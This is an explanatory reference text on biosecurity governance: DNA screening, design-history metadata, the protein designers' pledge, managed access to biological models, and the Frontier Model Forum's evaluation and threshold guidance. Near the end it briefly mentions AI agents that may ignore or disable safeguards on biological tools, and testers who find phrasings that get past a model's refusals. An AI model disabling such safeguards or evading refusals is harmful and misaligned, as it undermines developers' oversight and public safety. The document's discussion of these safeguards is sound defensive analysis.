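Even with the upgrades, the tools' scores in the study ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 at 50 nucleotides, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means every label is right and 0 is no better than chance. The authors warn that a tool that does well against ordinary threats may do less well against heavily engineered ones, which makes it harder for a provider to choose. The published charts identify the tools only by number, so providers can't use them to compare products. This anonymity may well have made it easier for competing companies to take part.

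The result is reassuring, but only about a fairly narrow question. The study used only redesigned sequences from the earlier project that at least three of the four tools had already detected at full length. It therefore shows that screening that recognises a full design can usually recognise part of it too. It does not cover the designs that got through screening the first time, or those that newer AI tools could produce.

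Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve. One alternative is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model could learn, and proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case. As of July 2026, no such system was ready to screen real orders. For very short pieces of DNA, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues think even function prediction may not be enough, and providers will probably need to know more about the customer and related orders.

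### A design history to accompany the order

A provider could also ask how the customer arrived at the sequence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), a white paper written with the software company Lattice Automation, sets out a standard format for sharing this as metadata, which means information about a design other than the sequence itself.

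Under the proposal, design software would log each change as people work, recording the order of the changes and who made each one, when, and with which program. The log could also include the intended use and the results of any earlier biosecurity checks. It would stay with the design when a researcher moved it to another program.

The customer would order DNA in the usual way. If the provider's staff could not tell whether an order was safe, they would ask for the log, which the customer would send as a protected file exported by the design software. The provider would first check that the file belonged to the order by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the contents do. If the checksums did not match, the provider would reject the log. Otherwise, a reviewer could step back through earlier versions of the design.

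One of the white paper's examples is an ordinary laboratory project involving a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

| What happens in the laboratory | What the log would record |
|---|---|
| A postdoctoral researcher combines a plasmid from a public repository with sequences from another laboratory's paper | The repository's catalogue number and the published source |
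| The researcher modifies the design over 18 months | Each version and the changes made to it |
| A graduate student inherits the project, renames the plasmids and creates variants | The new names and how each variant differs |
| The student divides a plasmid that is too large to order in one piece | The settings used to divide it |
| A colleague corrects sections that are difficult to manufacture | The manufacturing problem and each correction |

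If the provider does not recognise one of the pieces, its staff today would probably email the student, who did not start the project and may not know where every part came from. With the log, a reviewer could trace the piece to a public repository or a published paper and approve the order. The white paper suggests researchers would get faster approvals and a better record of their own work.

The example also depends on the log surviving 18 months, a change of owner and several programs, all of which must support the format. According to the white paper, even an incomplete history can help if it shows whether the work roughly matches what the customer says.

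Privacy is a more serious difficulty. The log would contain names and times, and the white paper presents it as a "digital fingerprint" that could identify the people behind a design. This would help investigators, but it would also give suppliers a detailed record of who in a laboratory did what, and when. A workable standard would need to limit how long providers keep these files and who may read them, but the proposal concentrates on the data format.

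To protect trade secrets, the white paper keeps the log separate from the sequence. An entry could state that someone deleted letters 10 to 20 without revealing what they were, but a reviewer would need those letters to reconstruct the earlier version. A company therefore can't fully hide its abandoned designs while letting the provider replay the design history. Drug developers would have good reason to hide theirs, since their failed designs may be as revealing as their successful ones.

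Customers could also falsify the metadata, so the proposal would have the design software encrypt or digitally sign the log to prevent later edits. This protects the log only after the software has produced it, so the white paper has to assume that the software itself is not compromised. That is a strong assumption, because many design tools are open source and anyone can modify them. A statement of intended use would still rest on the customer's word. A missing log would prove little, since for years most honest customers would not have one either. The format therefore seems better suited to clearing legitimate orders quickly than to catching customers determined to deceive.

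The Nuclear Threat Initiative and Lattice Automation have released free software that implements the format, and they planned to test it against eleven criteria, including a simulated attack. Densmore, Wheeler and colleagues, who wrote the white paper, planned to look for design-tool developers and DNA providers to try it. They thank people at Twist, Aclid and the protein-design company Cradle, but name no company that has adopted the format. Software makers have little reason to build the feature until providers ask for the logs, and a provider that insisted on them today would risk losing orders.

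## The protein designers' pledge and safeguards on biological AI models

Logging how a design came about would require help from the people who write protein design software. Many leading researchers in that field had already published ten voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design in March 2024, and 186 scientists had signed by April 2025. Signers promise, among other things, to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders and to look for risks in their own software. Nobody checks whether they keep these promises. Very few biological AI models have any documented safeguard.

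### How the designers wrote their pledge

The pledge began with an AI safety meeting that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design hosted in October 2023. UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit* reports that leading academics attended, along with people from industry, philanthropy and government, including the White House science office. Afterwards the institute joined a wider effort to draft voluntary guidelines.

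The pledge came out on 8 March 2024 at Winter RosettaCon, a conference in Boston on biomolecular engineering. More than 90 researchers had signed by then, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). A week later there were 154, according to Rosetta Commons' message to its members, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). Only 32 more signed over the next thirteen months, so most signatories had joined within a week of its release.

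The signers are mainly scientists who lead research teams. They include two Nobel laureates, Frances Arnold and David Baker (the institute's director), as well as researchers at Peking University, Merck and Microsoft. People outside the field could sign a separate list of supporters. Its signers include several people from the DNA industry, among them James Diggans of the IGSC and Emily Leproust of Twist, and Nancy Connell, who had worked on IEEE's life-sciences group.

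The text, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), follows each commitment with suggestions for carrying it out.

| What signers promise | One suggested way to do it |
|---|---|
| Do research that benefits society, and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Work with governments and funders on research goals |
| Support preparation for disease outbreaks and other emergencies | Join a team that can develop treatments or tests quickly |
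| Buy DNA only from providers that show they follow industry-standard screening | Create and share a list of such providers |
| Support better DNA screening | Take part in secure exercises that look for gaps |
| Keep evaluating their own design software, and reduce any meaningful risks | Test before release, and limit release if a risk can't be resolved |
| Support better methods of evaluation | Develop evaluation frameworks with others |
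| Review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Include regulators as well as scientists |
| Report concerning research practices | Tell the authorities if someone breaks the law |
| Communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Describe both when publishing new software |
| Revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | Discuss them with students and at conferences |

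A promise to "support" something is hard to break because almost any contribution would count. Keeping the promise to evaluate software takes more work, but developers decide for themselves which risks are meaningful.

### Buying DNA only from companies that screen

The pledge relies heavily on DNA screening because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Meta who is on the list of supporters, took this argument further in a post quoted by DailyAI, calling for controls on synthesis machines and not on AI research. This position is convenient for AI researchers because it leaves most of the work to another industry.

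The signers' promise to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders helps those companies by reducing the commercial advantage of skipping screening. How much it helps depends on how much DNA the signers buy, and there is no published figure for that. Some signers work for large drug companies, but they signed as individuals, so the promise doesn't bind their employers.

The pledge also leaves "industry-standard" undefined. In March 2024 the obvious candidates were the IGSC's protocol and the ISO standard published that month, but nobody could certify a provider's sequence screening against either. A signer would probably have relied on IGSC membership or the company's self-attestation. Yet nearly all the IGSC members in MIT's disputed test had filled the orders for 1918 influenza fragments. A laboratory could have bought from any of them without breaking the pledge.

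Even so, this promise is the easiest of the ten to check, because a laboratory's invoices show where its DNA came from. The text also suggests making the use of screened DNA a condition of publication. If journals required this, the norm would also apply to scientists who never signed the pledge.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

The pledge has no deadlines, monitoring or penalties. It doesn't specify how often the secure meetings should be held or who should receive reports of worrying research. Signers are to carry out the commitments in whatever ways are "appropriate for them". GeekWire reported at the launch that the organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments.

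Before the drafting began, the Institute for Protein Design (2023) argued that voluntary commitments can set community standards and encourage individual scientists to behave ethically, for example by obliging them to report concerning research. The signers state in the pledge that the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweigh the potential for harm. On that view, they were preparing for future tools, and strict enforcement would have been disproportionate to the danger.

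There is also a practical reason, though the pledge doesn't mention it. The first signers came from more than 20 countries, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and no single employer, funder or regulator has authority over them all. But according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, self-regulation is less likely to succeed for biological tools than for the leading chatbots, because many research groups in many countries make the tools, while a handful of companies make the chatbots.

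According to an editorial comment in *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, the pledge contains many general principles but relatively few concrete actions. The comment also suggested that the pledge might reassure the public and prevent burdensome regulation, which would benefit the signers even if they changed nothing in their laboratories.

The community has at least kept meeting. Rosetta Commons (2025) lists a biosecurity roundtable in August 2024, a workshop in Copenhagen that November and a survey of its members, all of which informed a response to an official request for information on the safety of chemical and biological models. Another workshop in January 2025 produced recommended actions on DNA screening and on weighing the risks and benefits of design tools, according to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. These events suggest that the promise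 to hold regular reviews had some effect. There is no comparable record of what individual signers have done about their software or their DNA orders.

### How many models have safeguards

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a dataset of more than 360 biological models, chosen mainly for their capability, size or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% had any safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on access. The widely repeated figure of 3% of 375 tools probably comes from this count.

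Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The researchers found about 34,000 papers in academic databases and used language models to select the relevant ones and extract the details. They checked 72 notable models by hand, along with every model recorded as having a safeguard. They found safeguards on 3.2% of the models. The two surveys chose their models differently, so the slightly higher figure isn't evidence of improvement.

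The 3.2% also includes general-purpose models, nearly all of which have safeguards. Working back from Epoch AI's rounded percentages gives these approximate numbers:

| | Leading general-purpose models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 21 | 17 |
| Risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | 19 | 9 |

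About one biological model in 70 has a safeguard, and fewer than one in 100 has a reported test of the kind that the pledge's signers promise to run. Of the 17 models with safeguards, about 11 had safety training or a similar technical measure, six had filtered training data, and one screened requests or outputs during use. Some of the 17 may be research agents built on a chatbot, since Epoch AI counts those in the same group.

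The true percentages could be somewhat higher, because the survey relies on what developers wrote in their papers, and the hand checks were more likely to catch a safeguard recorded by mistake than one the software had missed. A bigger problem is that many of these models don't need a safeguard. A program that predicts whether a drug will bind to a human protein is of little use for making a weapon, and counting it as unprotected makes the field look more careless than it is.

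RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the models that do need attention. They sorted tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and picked 57 of the most advanced. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria 2026) puts the starting list at 1,131 tools, slightly more than the published total Chan and colleagues cite. The two organisations then scored each of the 57 on how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they needed a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

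About half of even the most advanced tools therefore seemed acceptable as they were. The red group is the concern, and most of it is fully open source. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names avoids giving would-be attackers a list of tools to look for, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether any of the 13 has since gained a safeguard.

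RAND is building an observatory that will assess new tools, publish summaries and share details with governments. It will include a calculator in which developers enter a model's characteristics and get an estimate of its risk. RAND says the estimate will not be a safety certificate. The calculator could still help signers who want to evaluate their software but don't know where to start.

### Whether signing makes a difference

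Nobody appears to have measured whether signers protect their models more often than other developers do. The best-known examples don't settle the question. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who helped lead the work on Evo 2, both signed, and so did Alexander Rives, a founder of the company behind the protein model ESM3. Both models have safeguards. But Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers, and the company still consulted outside experts and restricted access to AlphaFold 3. (Two of its researchers had signed by April 2025.)

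Researchers could properly compare signers with non-signers by matching each model's authors against the list of signers. Epoch AI's records link each model to a paper and its authors, and although the public version omits the safeguard data, researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. The result would be shaky, because only about 17 models have safeguards. It would also need careful interpretation, because signers tend to run prominent laboratories that build more capable models, and they may have signed because they already cared about the subject. The fairest test would compare similar models from the same signers before and after March 2024.

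### Leaving data out of training

One of the two main safeguards for biological models is to exclude some data from their training. Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses that infect humans. EvolutionaryScale, which makes ESM3, left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the smaller version that it released openly. It also adapted an existing performance benchmark to test for risk, an approach that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) called promising when very few public methods existed.

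Data exclusion suits academic developers because they do the work once and don't have to vet users afterwards. Excluding data from a popular model's training could also limit dozens of models adapted from it. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey is an adapted version of an earlier model, and 58 of them come from a single family, ESM-2. But further training can partly undo the exclusion if the model's weights are public.

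Some funders apply the same idea before a developer begins work. One small foundation that supplies data for training biological models removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes the foundation in one of its six case studies, though the paper is mainly about the other safeguard, controlling who can use a finished model.

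### NTI's forum on AI and biology

The pledge tells developers to limit the release of a model with serious unresolved risks but doesn't explain how. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has been working on this question through its AIxBio Global Forum, which first met online in April 2024. NTI reports that more than 25 people took part, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria.

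NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* reports more than 25 current members and names those who wished to be listed. They include Diggans, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Piers Millett of IBBIS and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. Two working groups, one on biological design tools and the other on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, prepare material for the full Forum to discuss. NTI's description mentions no votes or appeals. The Forum produces advice and has no rules for its members that it could enforce.

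More than 50 experts took part in the working groups' first sessions in autumn 2024, according to Teran, an NTI consultant. The group on design tools discussed managed access and the metadata format for DNA orders. In July 2025, more than 35 experts issued a statement through the Forum. They asked research funders to consider biosecurity when awarding money, and governments to promote good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*.

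The newest group, which NTI runs with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to make tests of AI models' biological abilities comparable between organisations. In the group's overview, NTI (2026) cautions that none of these evaluations measures biological risk directly. A test might show what a model can do, whether a safeguard works or how much a person improves with AI help, and developers can mistake one of these results for another.

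### Four levels of access

NTI published Carter and Butchello's framework in January 2026. The two interviewed people behind the six case studies and then 15 others, and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed, but Carter and Butchello decided what to write.

The framework considers how dangerous a tool could be and how much of it the user would get. A developer that hosts the model and takes requests through an interface keeps some control over its use, so the framework requires less of those users than of people who receive the whole model, including its weights.

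| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model for designing one common gene therapy virus so that the immune system doesn't block it | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
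| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and checked against new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason for access |

Suppose a university group has built the gene therapy model in the third row. If the group hosts the model, it checks each user's email address or phone number and their affiliation with a suitable institution. If it shares the weights, it should also confirm each user's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. Its licence should forbid users from passing the model on. For a tool at the highest level, the group would verify the user's project, for example by checking a grant document.

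Carter and Butchello modelled these checks on customer screening by DNA providers. Even their strictest level is less demanding than what providers often require before selling a dangerous sequence, because a model supplies only information. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) instead proposes adapting the rules that require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious patterns over time.

The framework is nevertheless stricter than much current practice. The example at level 2 resembles Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, whose weights researchers can download. Under the framework, their developers would at least ask who was downloading them, unless the missing data put the models at the lowest level. Carter and Butchello leave room for such judgements because there is no established way to assign a level. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a 2026 forum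 post, argues that even basic measurements of what these models can do are missing.

Withholding a model's weights is also of limited use if everything needed to recreate them is public. Epoch AI found that only 23% of models have open weights, but 46% share their training data and 28% their training code. Most models are small enough that computing power isn't much of a barrier to retraining them.

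### Openness and security

When scientists publish their models in full, others can check the results, find mistakes and adapt the work to new problems. Many journals and funders require openness for these reasons, so restricting a model can harm a researcher's career. One US national laboratory in the case studies built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States and restricted it to government use. Its researchers then found few journals willing to publish their results.

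Restrictions can also be unfair, because checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Researchers interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also said that the safeguards on general-purpose models often interfered with legitimate biology research.

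The security case for restricting models rests mainly on the fact that a developer can't take back a published model, even if it proves more dangerous than expected. Evidence that such tools would help an attacker remains limited, and Peppin et al. (2025) judged research on AI and biological risk to be still at an early stage. But firm evidence may arrive only after a model has been published, when it is too late to restrict it.

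Carter and Butchello argue that the two aims conflict less than they seem to. Published code is of little use to a biologist who can't program or lacks the computers to run it, and a hosted version with a simple interface would be more useful. This argument is persuasive for people who only want to use a model, though a hosted version lasts only as long as someone pays for it. It is less persuasive for people who want to examine or rebuild a model. The framework tries to accommodate them by treating peer review and further development as legitimate reasons for full access.

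The pledge and the framework still differ on where to start. The pledge starts from openness and supports restricting a model only after someone identifies a meaningful risk that can't be resolved. It also warns against exaggerating risks to justify limiting open science. The framework calls for some identification from level 2 upwards, based on what a model might be able to do. For most tools, both approaches favor publishing. They differ over general models with broad abilities that nobody has fully tested, which other developers build on.

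### Signs of uptake

There is little evidence so far that developers are adopting NTI's framework. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and took part in the project, has committed to a platform that would give broad and fair access to its biological AI tools. Another funder in the case studies was considering different levels of access for different users. Both were working on the problem before the framework came out, so it may have helped them without being the cause. No developer has publicly said that it assigns its models to the four levels.

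Cost is one likely reason. A registration form costs little to create, but someone has to keep checking applicants after the student who set it up has left. Small organisations in the case studies also mentioned legal fees and the price of hosting, while the national laboratories already had the staff and computers. The framework therefore recommends that funders pay for hosting and support shared platforms. Some commercial platforms already require users to register, though mostly for business reasons.

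Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI, wrote that the organisation would next define the risk levels more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. RAND also supported the idea in August 2026, when it recommended protecting biological tools and datasets as one of nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

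Much of this work depends on one funder, Sentinel Bio. It paid for both of Epoch AI's surveys and for NTI's framework, backs the protein designers' commitments and has a seat on the Forum. Without its funding, there would be far less public information about safeguards on biological models. But a developer who doubts that the problem is serious will notice that the same organisation is helping to pay both for measuring it and for a proposed solution.

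## The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biological risk

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation funded and run by six developers of leading general-purpose models. It published four papers on biological risk between December 2024 and July 2025. The papers give developers common names for tests and safeguards, advise them on which results to publish, and describe a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which a developer says it will add tests or safeguards. All six members have adopted this threshold in some form, but each company decides for itself when a model has reached it.

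### Six members and their meetings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy models near the state of the art, according to the Forum's *Membership*. The company must also have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and promise at least three years of financial support.

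The Forum is funded by its members' fees and governed by a board of their representatives, according to *Our mission*. It has the same US tax classification as trade associations, though it says it does not lobby. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Most of the six board members listed in the report work in policy or public affairs, and none has a job title in biology.

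The Forum's biological expertise comes from a working group, which its *AI-Bio Workstream* describes as a mix of members' own specialists and outside researchers in fields from virology to pandemic preparedness. The papers come out of the group's closed meetings, which the annual report calls "bi-monthly". Experts review each paper before the Forum publishes it, because a careless one could help someone build a biological weapon. The papers don't name the outside experts or explain who settles disagreements.

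According to a footnote in the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), many experts wanted developers to tell the public how they had boosted a model's abilities for a test, for example by giving it extra tools. There was no consensus, so the Forum recommended sharing these details only with trusted specialists.

The Forum can work more openly than this. When it released a method for rating attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards of AI models, it invited public comments until 21 December 2026 (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). Secrecy is easier to justify in biology, but a list of test types contains little that an attacker could use, so the Forum could probably have invited comments on at least that paper.

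### Common names for tests and safeguards

That list was the first of the four papers, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which the Forum published in December 2024. It sorts tests by method and by subject.

There are three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can repeat across models. In a red-team exercise, experts play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. The trial of 153 people doing laboratory tasks, described at the start of this reference, is an example.

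The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out research steps without a person. The distinction matters because a model can know a great deal of biology and still be little help to a beginner whose experiment has failed. Of the 18 public evaluations in the paper's appendix, 12 used benchmarks, which measure the model rather than the person using it, and six used controlled studies.

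The taxonomy leaves the choice of tests to each company. It sets no minimum number of participants for a study and no threshold score for concern.

At least one other group has used the Forum's definitions. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Forum's description of a benchmark, then criticises existing benchmarks for treating all attackers alike, when a small extremist cell would ask a chatbot very different questions from a state weapons programme. The project had a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's four founding members and several philanthropists financed and which the Forum now manages. The citation is therefore weak evidence that the wider field has adopted the taxonomy.

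The last of the four papers, the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), classifies safeguards, as the first classified tests. It describes 15 technical safeguards and shows how many Forum members mention each one in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they handle severe risks.

| Where the safeguard appears | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
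| In every member's framework | 2 | Training the model to refuse harmful requests; automated monitoring of requests and answers |
| In some members' frameworks | 7 | Removing dangerous material from the training data; releasing a model in stages |
| Experimental or only proposed | 6 | Checking users' identities; secretly slowing or degrading answers to a suspicious user |

Only two of the 15 safeguards are common to all six companies. The Forum recommends using several layers that would fail for different reasons, and testing them once they are in place. It does not recommend a specific combination, because researchers are still working out how well each safeguard withstands a determined attacker. A company that relied on refusals and monitoring and another that also filtered its data and staged its releases could therefore both fairly claim to follow the paper.

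The paper also covers measures outside the AI companies' control, such as the screening of DNA orders. AI company leaders supported making this screening mandatory in a 2026 letter.

The Forum's *Publications* lists two more papers touching on biology from July 2026. One is about testing models in several languages for biological and other severe risks. The other, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, covers AI agents that operate biological models for a user. It sets no new threshold, but it recommends testing the agent and the model together because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. It also warns that an agent may ignore or disable a safeguard built into a biological tool, so developers need to monitor what their agents do with such tools as well as what users type.

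### The novice threshold

The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, that of an "emerging industry consensus". It reports that all six members' frameworks contain a version of the same test. A model reaches the threshold if it is capable of "significantly enabling human individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" to acquire, make or use a biological weapon, judged against the other resources they could use.

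According to the Forum, companies chose thresholds based on a model's abilities as a compromise between two alternatives. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training are easy to apply but are a poor guide to what a model can do in biology. Thresholds based on the probability of an attack would measure the danger directly, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably.

A company whose model crosses the threshold should assess it further or add safeguards, but doesn't have to withhold it for that reason alone. The Forum reasons that a model could cross the threshold while an attack remained very difficult, because good advice doesn't supply a laboratory or the materials.

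The table shows how each company words its version. Most entries come from the Forum's May 2025 comparison. The later Anthropic wording comes from the edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The OpenAI wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach.

| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with what |
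|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Research and tools available to the public now |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources as of 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Research and tools available to the public now |
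| Microsoft | People with low skills (its "critical" level) or a science education (its "high" level) | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

All six are concerned with models that give serious help to people who would otherwise struggle to make a weapon, but differences appear when their wording is applied. Google DeepMind's version is about resources, so it seems to include a trained virologist with very little money, who is not a novice.

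The choice of comparison can matter even more. Suppose that beginners solve 20% of a set of laboratory problems with the tools of 2021, 30% with the online resources of 2023 and 45% with what anyone can use today. With a new model, they solve 50%. By OpenAI's comparison the model adds 30 percentage points, by Anthropic's 2025 comparison it adds 20, and by Amazon's it adds five. The same model could cross one company's line easily and fall well short of another's. (The numbers are invented, but the baselines are real.)

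The Forum sees merit both in comparing a new model with today's tools and in comparing it with those available in a fixed year. If the comparison is always with today's tools, each new model may look like a small step even as the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A fixed baseline year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as time passes.

The companies also do not define how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling one in 10,000 novices or all of them. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement on this, which makes their results hard to compare. It suggests that an agreed definition would be useful.

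The Forum also acknowledges that full consensus exists only on help for low-skilled people. Several members have a further threshold for help to experts, and these thresholds differ considerably. OpenAI's covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or one that could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Anthropic's current version covers a model that could substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists (perhaps hundreds of people) on a well-funded team developing a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

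This gap has become more important since 2025 because Anthropic now treats several of its models as past the novice threshold. The open question for those models is whether they have reached the expert threshold, for which the members have no common definition. "Emerging consensus" fairly describes the companies' concerns in May 2025 but overstates their agreement on how to measure them.

### Where the similarity came from

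The threshold paper could not have caused the similarities it reports, because it quotes frameworks the companies had already published. Anthropic (2026) dates the first edition of its policy to September 2023, two months after the Forum's launch and more than a year before the Forum's first biology paper. Anthropic has said it wanted to offer an example other companies could draw on, so some of the similarity probably comes from imitation.

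The Seoul commitments help explain why all six companies had a framework. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. The Forum describes its members' frameworks as following from those commitments. However, the commitments did not specify the content of a biological threshold, and the six companies could have chosen quite different ones.

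The Forum's meetings may have narrowed the choice. The Forum published general advice on the components of a safety framework in November 2024 and on thresholds in February 2025, when several members were preparing or revising their own frameworks. Its biology group was also bringing the companies' specialists together. The meetings have no public minutes, so outsiders can't distinguish what participants learned there from what they already agreed on.

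If the threshold paper had changed practice after May 2025, one would expect members to have moved closer together on the two matters it identified as unsettled, the meaning of "significant" and the choice of baseline. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the new novice threshold still uses "significantly help" without a number, and it no longer includes the 2023 baseline or any replacement. OpenAI's wording is older than the paper. For these two companies, at least, there is no sign that the paper affected either matter.

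Law explains little of the original similarity but may now be preserving it. The EU's final code of practice for general-purpose models and California's law on frontier AI both came after the threshold paper, although companies had seen drafts of the code. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 applies parts of its existing approach to both sets of rules. The companies' frameworks also influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Once a legislature has built on a company's framework, the company has less freedom to abandon it.

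### Who sees a test result

When each company applies a threshold for itself, what it tells other people matters a lot. The Forum's reporting paper of March 2025 sorts the information from a biological evaluation into three tiers by who should see it. Its general rule is that information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't help an attacker or give one ideas.

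In a hypothetical study, a developer tests an unreleased model with 80 volunteers who have science degrees. Half use the model and half use only the internet. The model group averages 62% on a set of questions about laboratory problems, and the internet-only group averages 41%. The testers also find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals.

| Tier | Audience | What the developer would share |
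|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The purpose and design of the study, the volunteers' backgrounds, the two averages, a harmless sample question, the overall risk level and the study's limits |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | The full attack scenario, the detailed method, an analysis of where the model helped, and how the testers boosted its abilities |
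| 3 | Those who need it to reduce the risk, such as the developer and national security agencies | The phrasing that got past the refusals, the private question set and details of the training data |

The result can change the tier. The developer would withhold any finding that pointed to the flaw in the refusals until it had fixed the flaw. It could share the details more widely after the fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. If it concluded that the 21-point gap put the model over its threshold, it might publish little more than the risk level. If the two groups had scored about the same and the developer had claimed that the model could not provide such help, some experts would want it to publish more than usual so that others could check the claim.

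The Forum's advice on naming tested models is harder to follow if the model has already been released. It says developers should name a publicly available model so that outside security experts can help, but should not publish which model was tested if the results reveal a flaw that could seriously increase the risk. Both recommendations apply to a released model with an unrepaired flaw.

Under this scheme, the public learns the least about the most alarming results. That is defensible if someone outside the company sees what is withheld, but the paper only recommends that companies share it. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They can share some of the withheld information this way, so a company's competitors are among the outsiders who learn the most.

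Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how much of this reaches the public. They label the company's two thresholds CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

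For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". It gave only vetted users direct access and released a version called Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards carried over from an earlier model. These cards provide the overall findings that the Forum's first tier calls for, and a rating with its uncertainty stated is more useful than a rating alone.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, questions whether the evidence behind the ratings is good enough. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it identifies dates from a system card of 28 May 2026, before either Mythos model came out. It calls on Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more studies with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

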